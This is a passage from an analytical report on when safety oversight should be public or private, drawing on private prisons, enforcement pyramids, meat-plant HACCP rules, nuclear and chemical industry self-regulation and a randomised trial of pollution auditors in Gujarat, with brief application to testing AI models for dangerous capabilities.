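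Hart and colleagues found little evidence on quality, but what they found fit the model. Private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10% cheaper per prisoner, mainly because of lower labour costs. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators discounted the difference because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently, and they rated all three highly. In New Jersey, a company called ESMOR submitted a low bid that assumed low wages and won a contract to detain immigrants. Some of its guards had previously guarded warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police.

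The American Correctional Association's 463 prison standards show how hard it is to close the gaps. They were fairly precise about food, down to calories and the time between meals, but their guidance on force was little more than that guards should use it for legitimate purposes and as a last resort. Many required a prison to have written rules without specifying what the rules should be.

Inspection contracts can have the same gaps. A government can require an inspector to visit every month, run a list of tests and employ qualified staff, but it can't easily require the staff to be curious about an odd reading. This may not matter much for a boiler, because it either holds pressure or doesn't, and a second inspector can repeat the test. In an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour in an AI model, a careless inspector and a careful one may both report finding nothing. That favours public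 inspectors, who gain less from cutting the search short. But methods for testing AI models need a lot of improvement, which favours contractors, so this reasoning doesn't settle who should do the search.

The government is the customer in this model. In private auditing, the customer is often the firm being inspected, which chooses and pays the auditor. Hart and colleagues considered letting convicts choose among private prisons so that competition might improve them, but rejected the idea because prisons would attract convicts by tolerating gangs, drugs and perhaps easy escapes. A firm choosing its own auditor is similarly tempted to pick a lenient one. Competition between auditors improves quality only if the people choosing them want a strict audit and can recognise one.

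### Why some tasks may need loyalty

The economist Oliver Williamson, who proposed the remediableness criterion, separately asked why public bureaucracies are so common when people widely believe they are inefficient. Williamson (1999) argued that they suit some tasks and not others, and concentrated on "sovereign transactions" such as foreign affairs. Probity, meaning loyalty and integrity, matters most in these tasks. A diplomat who negotiates at low cost but serves somebody else's interests does more harm than good, and a president may not discover the problem until the damage is done. Public employment offers weaker rewards for cutting costs, which can be an advantage for such tasks.

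Hart and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. A government can't write a contract for its foreign policy in advance, so it would have to renegotiate with a contractor, and probably pay, whenever it changed its mind. Their extreme example is a private company that owns a country's nuclear weapons and demands a huge payment in an emergency. A general could attempt the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. It might have to wait for a clear breach of contract before it could dismiss a contractor, and that could be too late.

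Williamson's argument is easy to apply too broadly. Dagdeviren and Robertson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, object that his framework is underdeveloped and mostly concerns sovereign administration. They also criticise his view that public governance should be a last resort, and argue that the framework does not suit services such as water and sanitation. Most safety inspections are probably more like running a waterworks than conducting diplomacy. Williamson's argument applies better to a few oversight tasks, such as handling military secrets or deciding whether to seize a dangerous system.

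A task can also call for independence rather than loyalty. *Governance as integrity* (2019), a historical study of internal oversight at the United Nations, examines independence as well as probity. An inspector who is loyal to a minister may be reluctant to report that the minister's favourite project is unsafe. A government that wants honest inspections of its own AI systems therefore has some reason to look for inspectors outside its ministries.

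### Comparing the two sides

Seven criteria cover most of what people argue about when they allocate a task. None of them always favours the same side.

| Criterion | Favours a private body when | Favours a public body when |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Skilled people will work for a private body but not for an agency | The task needs knowledge from across an industry, or from the security services |
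| Speed of revision | Technology changes faster than an agency can amend its rules | Outsiders need time to object, or the government may need to change course suddenly |
| Access to secrets | Firms will show a contractor what they would hide from the state | Inspectors need classified information, or a firm refuses to cooperate |
| Independence | The government has a stake in the result | The firm would choose and pay the private body |
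| Coercive power | Losing a certificate is punishment enough | Somebody must search premises, impose fines or shut down an unwilling firm |
| Democratic authority | The question is technical | The answer decides how much risk people must accept |
| Exposure to capture | Interest groups have more influence over the agency | The industry funds or staffs the private body |

Private bodies usually have the advantage in expertise because they can offer better pay and aren't bound by civil service rules. A legislature can reduce that advantage by raising inspectors' salaries, but it can't make an engineering society democratically accountable just by spending more.

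The need for speed can favour either body, depending on what has to change. When a law refers to a particular edition of a private code, as Alabama's boiler rules do, later improvements have no legal force until the state adopts them. A private body can revise its standard without waiting for anybody, whether to improve it or to weaken it. A government that wants to change what inspectors do can instruct its own employees, but a contractor may insist on a new price.

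The secrets a test requires affect which body can run it. A firm may let a private tester examine its designs under a confidentiality agreement but fear that a public agency would leak them or use them in a prosecution. The government may hold information about weapons that it won't share with a commercial laboratory. If a test needs both the designs and the weapons information, neither body can easily run it alone. A legal right to enter is also more reliable than a firm's cooperation, because a firm with something to hide can stop cooperating.

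Legal powers help only if somebody uses them. The immigration service had officials at the ESMOR centre and the right to enforce the contract, but it did not do all it could even when the company broke explicit terms. Hart and colleagues blame the weak incentives of a government bureaucracy. A government that contracts out a task therefore still needs a competent public body to supervise the contractor.

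Democratic authority matters most for setting goals. Hart and colleagues assume that the politician wants what society wants, so their model can show how to pursue a goal but not who should choose it. Leaving that choice to an expert body is especially hard to justify if its members would pay for a stricter rule.

Independence is a body's ability to judge a particular firm honestly, while capture concerns whom it serves over the years. When Hart and colleagues drop the assumption that politicians mean well, whether a politician privatises too much or too little depends on his motive. One who takes bribes will privatise too much, because a future contractor will pay a lot for a secure deal, while a future public manager won't pay for a job he can lose at any time. One who wants the votes of public employees will privatise too little. Knowing that politicians are self-interested is therefore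 not enough to choose between a public and a private body, and a reformer needs to find out whether bribery or patronage is the bigger local problem.

### When the criteria conflict

A test of whether an AI model could help somebody make a biological weapon has some features that favour a private body and others that favour a public one. The people who know how to get the most out of the model probably work for its developer or for private laboratories, and they need to revise the test with each new model, which favours a private body. But the test may need classified information, its thoroughness is hard to specify in a contract, and the developer has a large stake in the result, all of which favour a public body.

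Adding up scores doesn't resolve such a conflict, because there is no agreed set of weights. Suppose that a private laboratory scores 8 out of 10 for expertise and 4 for independence, while a public one scores 5 and 8. With equal weights the public laboratory wins by 13 to 12, but if expertise counts double, the private one wins by 20 to 18. People can therefore agree on every score and still favour different bodies. Shavell, and Hart and colleagues, avoid this difficulty by expressing everything in money, but nobody has an accepted way to price democratic authority or the risk of capture.

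Some criteria work better as minimum requirements than as scores. An inspector without legal power to enter can't inspect a firm that refuses entry, however expert the inspector is. Expertise also doesn't help a laboratory that can't lawfully see the classified half of a test. Applying such requirements first may eliminate so many candidates that the weights given to the other criteria matter little, but it may also eliminate every candidate.

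Another option is to divide the task further, as Stein and colleagues do with audits. A private laboratory could design and run most of the biological test, cleared officials could add the classified part, and an agency could decide what the results mean for the model's release. But every division creates a point where information can be lost or withheld. At the New Jersey detention centre, a private company, ESMOR, ran the building while public officials oversaw it on site, and ESMOR told its guards not to share information with the officials.

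## When should private governance complement state rules?

Public and private rules affect each other. A private scheme that keeps most firms compliant lets state inspectors concentrate on the rest, but it may also lead legislators to decide that a law is unnecessary. An analyst can therefore correctly judge which body is better at each task and still be wrong about how well they will work together.

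Writers on regulation disagree about when private governance helps state rules work. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite think private rules work when the state can punish firms that break them. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer would have the state order firms in some industries to write their own safety plans. Michael Vandenbergh favors private rules where the state isn't acting, while several economists warn that firms sometimes adopt such rules to stop the state from acting.

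### From persuasion to punishment

Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* argues that an agency should decide how tough to be by watching how a firm behaves. Its best-known idea is the enforcement pyramid, a ladder of sanctions with a wide base because the agency should settle most cases there. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes steps that run from persuasion to the loss of a licence. Suppose an inspector finds that a nursing home has too few nurses at night:

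1. The inspector explains why night nurses matter and asks the manager to hire more.
2. If nothing changes, the agency sends a warning letter with a deadline.
3. If the deadline passes, the agency fines the owner.
4. If the owner still refuses, prosecutors bring criminal charges.
5. As a last resort, the agency revokes the home's licence.

If the owner hires the nurses at any point, the agency goes back to persuasion.

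An agency's threat is more believable when it has several sanctions of increasing severity. Suppose a nursing home owner saves $200,000 by not hiring a nurse. Closing the home could cost the owner $20 million, but it would also put frail residents on the street. If closure is the agency's only sanction, the owner may therefore think it only 0.5% likely, expect to lose $100,000, and keep the saving. If the agency can also impose a $300,000 fine, and the owner thinks that 80% likely, the expected loss from the fine alone is $240,000, so hiring the nurse is cheaper. The severe sanctions still matter, because an owner who could ignore a fine without consequences wouldn't pay it. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation* that showing the agency can escalate "motivates cooperative problem solving at the base of the pyramid".

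Ayres and Braithwaite drew a similar pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and direct state commands higher up. Enforced self-regulation sits between them. Each firm writes its own rules, the agency approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. In his 1982 article *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite started from the criminal justice system's failure to control corporations. He doubted that modest increases in enforcement budgets would fix this, so he looked for ways to make firms do more of the regulatory work.

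The best argument for the pyramid is that an agency can't tell in advance which firms mean well. If it punishes every firm, it antagonises those that would have complied anyway, and if it trusts every firm, the others exploit it. Under the pyramid, firms show by their conduct which kind they are. This works only if the agency deals with the same firms repeatedly, notices whether they have complied, and is willing to use every step.

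The pyramid also requires that the harm done during the early steps be tolerable. A nursing home with too few nurses for a month may do serious harm, but an agency can still correct the problem. If a single violation could kill thousands of people, persuasion is a poor place to start. The agency can start higher up the pyramid, but it then has to judge the danger before seeing how the firm responds, which the pyramid was designed to avoid.

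Other critics think the pyramid has attracted too much attention. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that it appealed to officials because it endorsed the professional autonomy they wanted. He argues that scholars then reduced responsive regulation to the pyramid and neglected the moral and political questions about regulating capitalist economies that were central to Ayres and Braithwaite. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* raises the question of how the wider public reacts, including whether people keep their moral support for a law and its maker's authority. An agency that wins a firm's cooperation by being lenient may lose some of that support.

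### Requiring firms to plan

An agency can climb the enforcement pyramid only if it has a rule to enforce. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of rule by the stage of production they target. A technology-based rule specifies the equipment or methods a firm must use, such as the refrigerators in a meat plant. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on *Salmonella* in the finished meat, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own risks, such as where bacteria could get in, and plan how to control them.

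The choice depends mainly on whether the government can measure results cheaply, and whether firms are similar to each other and stable over time.

| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Technology or performance rules | Performance rules |
| Results are hard to measure | Technology rules | Management rules |

Performance rules are generally better than technology rules when the government can measure results, because each firm can look for the cheapest solution. Carbon dioxide is a good candidate because a regulator can calculate a plant's emissions from its fuel without installing a detector. Technology rules are better when results are hard to measure but one solution suits everybody. Boilers roughly fit this description, because explosions are too rare to show which owners are careful, and engineers know how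 to build a safe boiler. Under technology rules, however, firms may stop looking for anything better than the required equipment.

Management rules are mainly for cases where it is impractical either to test the product or to prescribe the same steps for every firm. American meat inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which doesn't detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but the meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Processing plants also vary too much for one set of instructions. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore required meat and poultry firms to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under this system, each firm lists the hazards at every stage, identifies the points where it can control them, and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then checks that the limits are met,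 corrects any failures and keeps records for government inspectors.

Coglianese and Lazer model whether the state should require firms to make a plan, carry it out, or both. A firm pays C to make a plan, then learns M, its profit or loss from carrying out the plan. P₁ is the expected penalty for not planning, and P₂ is the expected penalty for planning but not following through. The firm will plan if E(M) − C > −P₁, where E(M) is the value of M it expects before planning. It will then carry out the plan if M > −P₂.

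If the state forces firms to carry out good plans, it may also have to require the planning, because firms may avoid studies that could lead to costly obligations. Suppose a factory sees a 10% chance that studying its chemicals will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study's expected value to the factory is $100,000, so the factory will go ahead if the study costs $50,000. Now the state announces that it will make firms carry out any change that helps the public, and the factory sees another 10% chance that the study will reveal such a change, which would cost the factory $2 million. The study's expected value falls to −$100,000, and the factory cancels it. To get the study done, the state would have to make the expected penalty for not planning more than $150,000.

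Requiring firms only to make a plan can work if their interests are close enough to the public's. Massachusetts makes large users of toxic chemicals study how to use less, but doesn't make them act on the results. In one survey, about 80% of facilities carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Food safety rules need to require firms both to make a plan and to carry it out. Illnesses are hard to trace to a particular plant, so a careless plant often doesn't bear the cost of those it causes.

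Firms know their own processes better than any inspector, which is the best argument for management rules, but they can use the same knowledge to hide problems. A firm can safely leave out of its plan a hazard that only it could find. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge this difficulty and recommend more frequent government inspections, independent auditors or committees that include workers. If the firm chooses and pays the auditors, the state has to check their work too.

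The early results of HACCP were mixed. The Food and Drug Administration could visit each fish processor only once a year, and about half the time the production line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running. USDA inspectors were present at every meat plant, but they could only check whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete.

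Meat still seems to have become safer. *Salmonella* became about 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product, and illness from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons don't control for other causes. The *Salmonella* figures are better evidence because they concern the plants themselves, while illness also depends on kitchens and restaurants. The USDA set performance standards for bacteria alongside HACCP, and those may explain some of the improvement.

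It is also hard to decide how detailed the planning rules should be. Massachusetts asks firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort", which gives inspectors little to enforce and makes it easy for a friendly one to excuse a bad plan. But if the rules are too specific, firms lose the freedom that justified this approach. The Food and Drug Administration compromised by keeping its binding rules general and publishing detailed guidance, which firms may depart from if they can show that their own method is as safe.

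### Filling a gap that the state has left

Management rules require a government that is willing to make them and has authority over the firms. Sometimes a government has neither the will nor the authority, and private governance may be the only kind available. In *Beyond gridlock* (2015), Vandenbergh and Gilligan make this argument about climate change. They agreed with most economists that a carbon price would be the best government response, but thought one was unlikely within a decade. They wanted companies, investors and households to cut emissions in the meantime.

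Walmart, for example, worked with the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, to obtain 20 million tons of greenhouse gas reductions from its suppliers around the world. A large buyer can put environmental requirements in its contracts, and a supplier that wants the business has to meet them. This works even in countries where the buyer's own government has no authority. Many reductions also save energy and therefore money, so companies can have a financial reason to make them.

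Vandenbergh and Gilligan think that private efforts could cut emissions by an average of a billion tons a year between 2016 and 2025. Walmart's entire reduction equals about a week of cuts at that rate, so it shows that the mechanism can work, but not on that scale. Legal Planet's *Going Private*, a review of their later book, finds a strong case for the potential of private action. It explains that Vandenbergh and Gilligan consider relying on a single strategy, such as a national emissions trading scheme, a mistake.

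The case for private governance is strongest when no law can be passed, because under Williamson's remediableness criterion the fair comparison is then with having no law. A private scheme also needs somebody with leverage over the firms. A supermarket has leverage over a supplier because it can refuse to buy, but no single customer has that leverage over a mine that sells to dozens of anonymous traders.

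The main objection is that private governance may help cause the gap in state rules that it is meant to fill. Vandenbergh and Gilligan wanted private action to gain time for a carbon price, but Vanderbilt University's *Private Climate Governance Primer* (2025) still describes political gridlock, and notes that the United States has passed no federal pollution control legislation since the 1992 climate agreement. The lack of a law can't by itself show whether private action was even more necessary than they thought or whether its visibility made politicians feel less need to act.

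### Self-regulation to prevent a law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model firms that clean up voluntarily to prevent a stricter law. People who want the law have to spend time and money organising and lobbying to influence policy. The firms act first, and if they clean up enough, the additional benefit of a law no longer justifies a campaign.

Suppose each unit of pollution a factory removes is worth $4 million to local residents, and removing z units costs the factory z²/4 million dollars. A law would require it to remove 8 units, which is the best level for society, and a campaign to pass the law would cost the residents $12 million. If the factory does nothing, they will campaign, because 8 units are worth $32 million to them. If it voluntarily removes 5 units, the law would add only 3 more, worth $12 million. That equals the cost of the campaign,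 so the residents have nothing to gain from it.

| What happens | Residents | Factory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents campaign and get the law | 20 | −16 | 4 |
| Factory removes 5 units and nobody campaigns | 20 | −6.25 | 13.75 |
| Legislature passes the law without a campaign | 32 | −16 | 16 |
| Factory promises 5 units, removes none, and nobody campaigns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, preventing the campaign benefits society by $9.75 million. The factory gets all of that, but the residents are no worse off, because the factory has to offer them as much as they could get by campaigning. Maxwell and colleagues derive conditions under which self-regulation makes nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

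The result changes if the legislature would have passed the law anyway. The factory's offer then costs the residents $12 million and saves the factory only $9.75 million, so society loses. The result also changes if residents can't tell whether the factory has kept its promise. And if organising a campaign costs more than $32 million, the factory has nothing to fear and so no reason to clean up. Komesar's work suggests this is likely when many people each lose a little, so the people who most need a law may not even get a voluntary substitute.

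Firms can also influence the law itself. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, firms sometimes lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from acting responsibly under them. Whether corporate responsibility helps society on balance depends on how costly political capture is. A company's good conduct under a weak law is therefore poor evidence that the law is harmless, especially if the company lobbied for it.

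A regulator also changes what activists want. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator who may step in. Without the regulator, activists boycott to make the firm regulate itself. When there is a regulator, the firm regulates itself to prevent public rules, and activists boycott to make those rules more likely.

Experiments show that voluntary programmes can reduce the demand for laws. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Judging a private scheme by its membership is therefore risky, because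 full membership also makes a weak scheme most effective at preventing a law.

But Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found in two studies that an announced change in corporate practice can increase public support for a law requiring it, depending on people's politics. They were interested in contested practices such as selling cage-free eggs. Both results could be right. If one company changes, people may conclude that the change is affordable and its competitors have no excuse. If the whole industry changes, though, the problem may look solved. Neither set of experiments shows how often a legislature dropped a bill.

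### Does self-regulation need a threat?

The pyramid and the pre-emption model both assume that firms restrain themselves because the state might do something worse. In what political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy, private rules work when a government can credibly threaten to replace them with public ones. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert applied the idea to European industry in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008). They note that governments rely on private actors in technically complex areas for their greater expertise. A government that depends on an industry's expertise may not be very convincing when it threatens to write the rules itself.

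Maxwell and colleagues tested how the threat of regulation affects firms, with American data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the likelihood of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. This fits the claim, but the measure is imperfect, because members also complain to factories directly and may choose where to shop based on firms' pollution.

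A credible threat of legislation isn't always enough. Meyer studied self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves containers between ships, trains and lorries. The European Commission's threat to legislate seemed very credible, and public bodies had comparatively high control over the private process, but the threat still failed to produce the predicted result. Such threats may fail because they give firms a reason to want some private rule without helping them agree on which one, and a shared standard can cost some firms much more than others.

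Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

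This supports part of the shadow-of-hierarchy claim. Regular inspections seem to help, but a firm that is threatened individually may make a promise it doesn't intend to keep. Good firms may need little more than inspection and advice. The results also suggest that agencies should be careful about leaving known offenders at the base of the pyramid, because these firms can use a new compliance programme to delay the next sanction.

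### Signs that private rules are adding something

A private scheme adds to state rules if it makes firms behave better than they otherwise would and leaves the state able to act. An analyst can check whether behaviour improved because of the scheme by comparing members with similar firms outside it. Massachusetts credits its planning law for part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions, but several other New England states without comparable programmes also did better than the national average, which weakens the claim. A before-and-after figure that an industry publishes about itself is even weaker evidence.

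Another useful sign is how the industry reacts to a bill that would make its own standard compulsory. Firms that already meet the standard have little to lose and would gain if their competitors had to meet it too. If they oppose the bill and cite their voluntary scheme as the reason, they may be using the scheme to prevent a law, although they may also have honest objections to how the bill would work. Timing can help distinguish these motives. A scheme that appears while a bill is under consideration and loses its budget after the bill fails was probably meant to dissuade legislators from passing it.

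The state's own abilities are easier to observe. An agency that relies on private rules still needs staff who can tell a good safety plan from a bad one. Experience with meat plants shows that having an inspector in the building isn't enough. If those staff leave and nobody replaces them, the agency is becoming dependent on the private scheme, and its threat to take over becomes less believable each year.

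Another useful measure is the number of cases that the private body refers to the state. A body that expels a dangerous firm without telling anyone protects its own reputation but leaves the danger in place. If it reports the firm and the agency then inspects, fines or closes it, the private rules are making public enforcement more effective. If the private body in a large industry has reported no firms for ten years, an agency should inspect a few members before concluding that the industry is unusually safe.

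## How have private regulators and paid auditors performed in other industries?

Most evidence on private oversight comes from case studies of single industries, which can explain how an arrangement worked but rarely show what would have happened under a different one. An exception is the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists tested a new arrangement for pollution audits against the old one in a randomised trial. The table compares Gujarat with four American industries, including offshore drilling, where the regulator that failed was a public agency.

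| Industry | Who wrote the standards | Who checked the firms | Who paid for the checks | Who could punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A federal agency and an industry institute | Both | The plants, for the institute's checks | The agency |
| Chemicals (voluntary programme) | A trade association | The firms themselves | The firms | The association, by expelling a member |
| Factories in Gujarat | Government | Private auditors | The factories | A state agency |
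| Airliners | A federal agency | Largely the manufacturer's own staff | The manufacturer | The agency |
| Offshore drilling | A federal agency, which took many from a trade association | The agency's inspectors | The government | The agency |

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Companies uninvolved in the accident suffered too. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 100 new plants cancelled afterwards and no new licence in the next 32 years. Later in 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates plants, trains staff, analyses problems and helps struggling plants. The plants fund INPO, and no law required the industry to create it.

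The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect every American nuclear plant. It can't fine a plant or close it, so it relies partly on embarrassment. Every year the industry's chief executives meet in a closed session and see a ranking from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Insurance adds to the pressure. Jack Devanney, a blogger who thinks far more highly of INPO than of the federal regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

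That regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses plants and can shut them down. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* mentions that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. INPO therefore does sometimes report its members, although two referrals in almost twenty years is not many.

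*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), explains that nuclear companies paid to inspect each other because one more serious accident anywhere could have finished the whole industry. Suppose that an accident would cost the plant's owner $2 billion, and cost each of 50 other companies $200 million in cancelled projects and stricter rules. The others would lose $10 billion in total, five times as much as the owner. But a company that paid by itself to inspect a neighbour's plant would get only a fiftieth of the benefit to the others, so it probably wouldn't bother. A jointly funded inspectorate solves this problem by splitting the bill among the companies that benefit.

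Devanney emphasises reactor owners' shared financial liability under the Price-Anderson Act. If an accident does more damage than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, an arrangement he calls a "suicide pact". But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere, so the fear of losing the right to operate was probably the stronger motive.

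The evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker than its reputation suggests. Rees, who conducted well over a hundred interviews, describes a dramatic improvement from appalling safety practices. But INPO covers every plant, so its members can't be compared with non-members, and the government was tightening its own rules at the same time. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits the NRC's reforms between 1979 and 1985 with helping to make the industry relatively safe. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more regulation and greater enforcement after the accident, and gives some of the credit to protesters who learned enough engineering to identify individual plants' faults. INPO may well have deserved much of its praise, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

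### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry had a comparable shock in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

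The codes listed practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the results, which no outsider had to check. Although the association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled anyone.

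King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The number of members in the sample grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the facilities. Large factories pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so a simple comparison of emissions would have been misleading. King and Lenox constructed a fairer measure in several steps:

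1. They took each facility's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals and weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each narrow sector and year, they estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size.
3. They scored each facility by how far its actual releases were above or below that estimate.
4. They averaged the scores of each company's facilities, giving larger ones more weight, and calculated how much the company improved from one year to the next.

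Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement became statistically insignificant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left after 1990, so that test had few changes in membership to compare. King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it didn't make members improve faster.

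The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up, possibly because the programme made activists and neighbours pay more attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members would count a benefit of the programme against it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and the study didn't measure accidents or injuries to workers.

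The lack of sanctions would explain these results in two ways. Dirty companies gain the most from a respectable label, so they are keen to join, and once they have the label they have less reason to clean up. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, also found that companies had difficulty acting collectively under Responsible Care. This problem seems to have been less serious in the nuclear industry. King and Lenox point out that it had fewer companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC could punish the ones that cheated.

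The two industries were also protecting different things. Chemical companies that pollute a river suffer mainly if people find out, unlike fishermen who overfish a lake and soon catch less. King and Lenox observe that a chemical trade association can therefore protect its members by improving public perception instead of reducing pollution. Nuclear companies couldn't rely on public relations in the same way, because they couldn't have hidden another meltdown.

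When King and Lenox wrote, Responsible Care was moving towards checks by outside verifiers. They thought this might finally let the program separate clean companies from dirty ones. That would happen only if the verifiers told the truth about the companies that hired them.

### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of the more polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the system had several safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate from the board and had to renew it every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate.

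In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in their study, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently saving money by not taking all the readings.

The economists worked with the board on a two-year trial involving 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Half the plants, chosen at random, stopped hiring their own auditors and joined a new system with four differences:

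1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
4. In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500, which left the average fee unchanged.

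Under the old system, auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles in boiler smoke, but the repeated readings, or back-checks, found that 59% did. The auditors also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose a number just below the limit, because it attracts little attention.

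Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't hired them. Differences in skill or character can't easily explain this, which suggests that honest auditing depends heavily on how the audit market works.

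Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The 0.21 estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

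Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because plants slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better auditing improved behaviour only where a public body was likely to act on the results.

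### Who should pay the auditor?

The trial is the best evidence that a firm shouldn't choose and pay its own auditor, but it doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues tested them as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately and some would probably have failed alone. A higher fee does little if the auditor can also take a bribe. Back-checks do less if factories can still reward lenient auditors with more work, and random assignment isn't enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

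The evidence on the separate parts is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began. Auditors still working under the old system also became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants, which suggests that back-checks work on their own. Neither comparison was randomised, so other changes could have contributed.

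The reform appears to have been worth the money. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also followed the plants for only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

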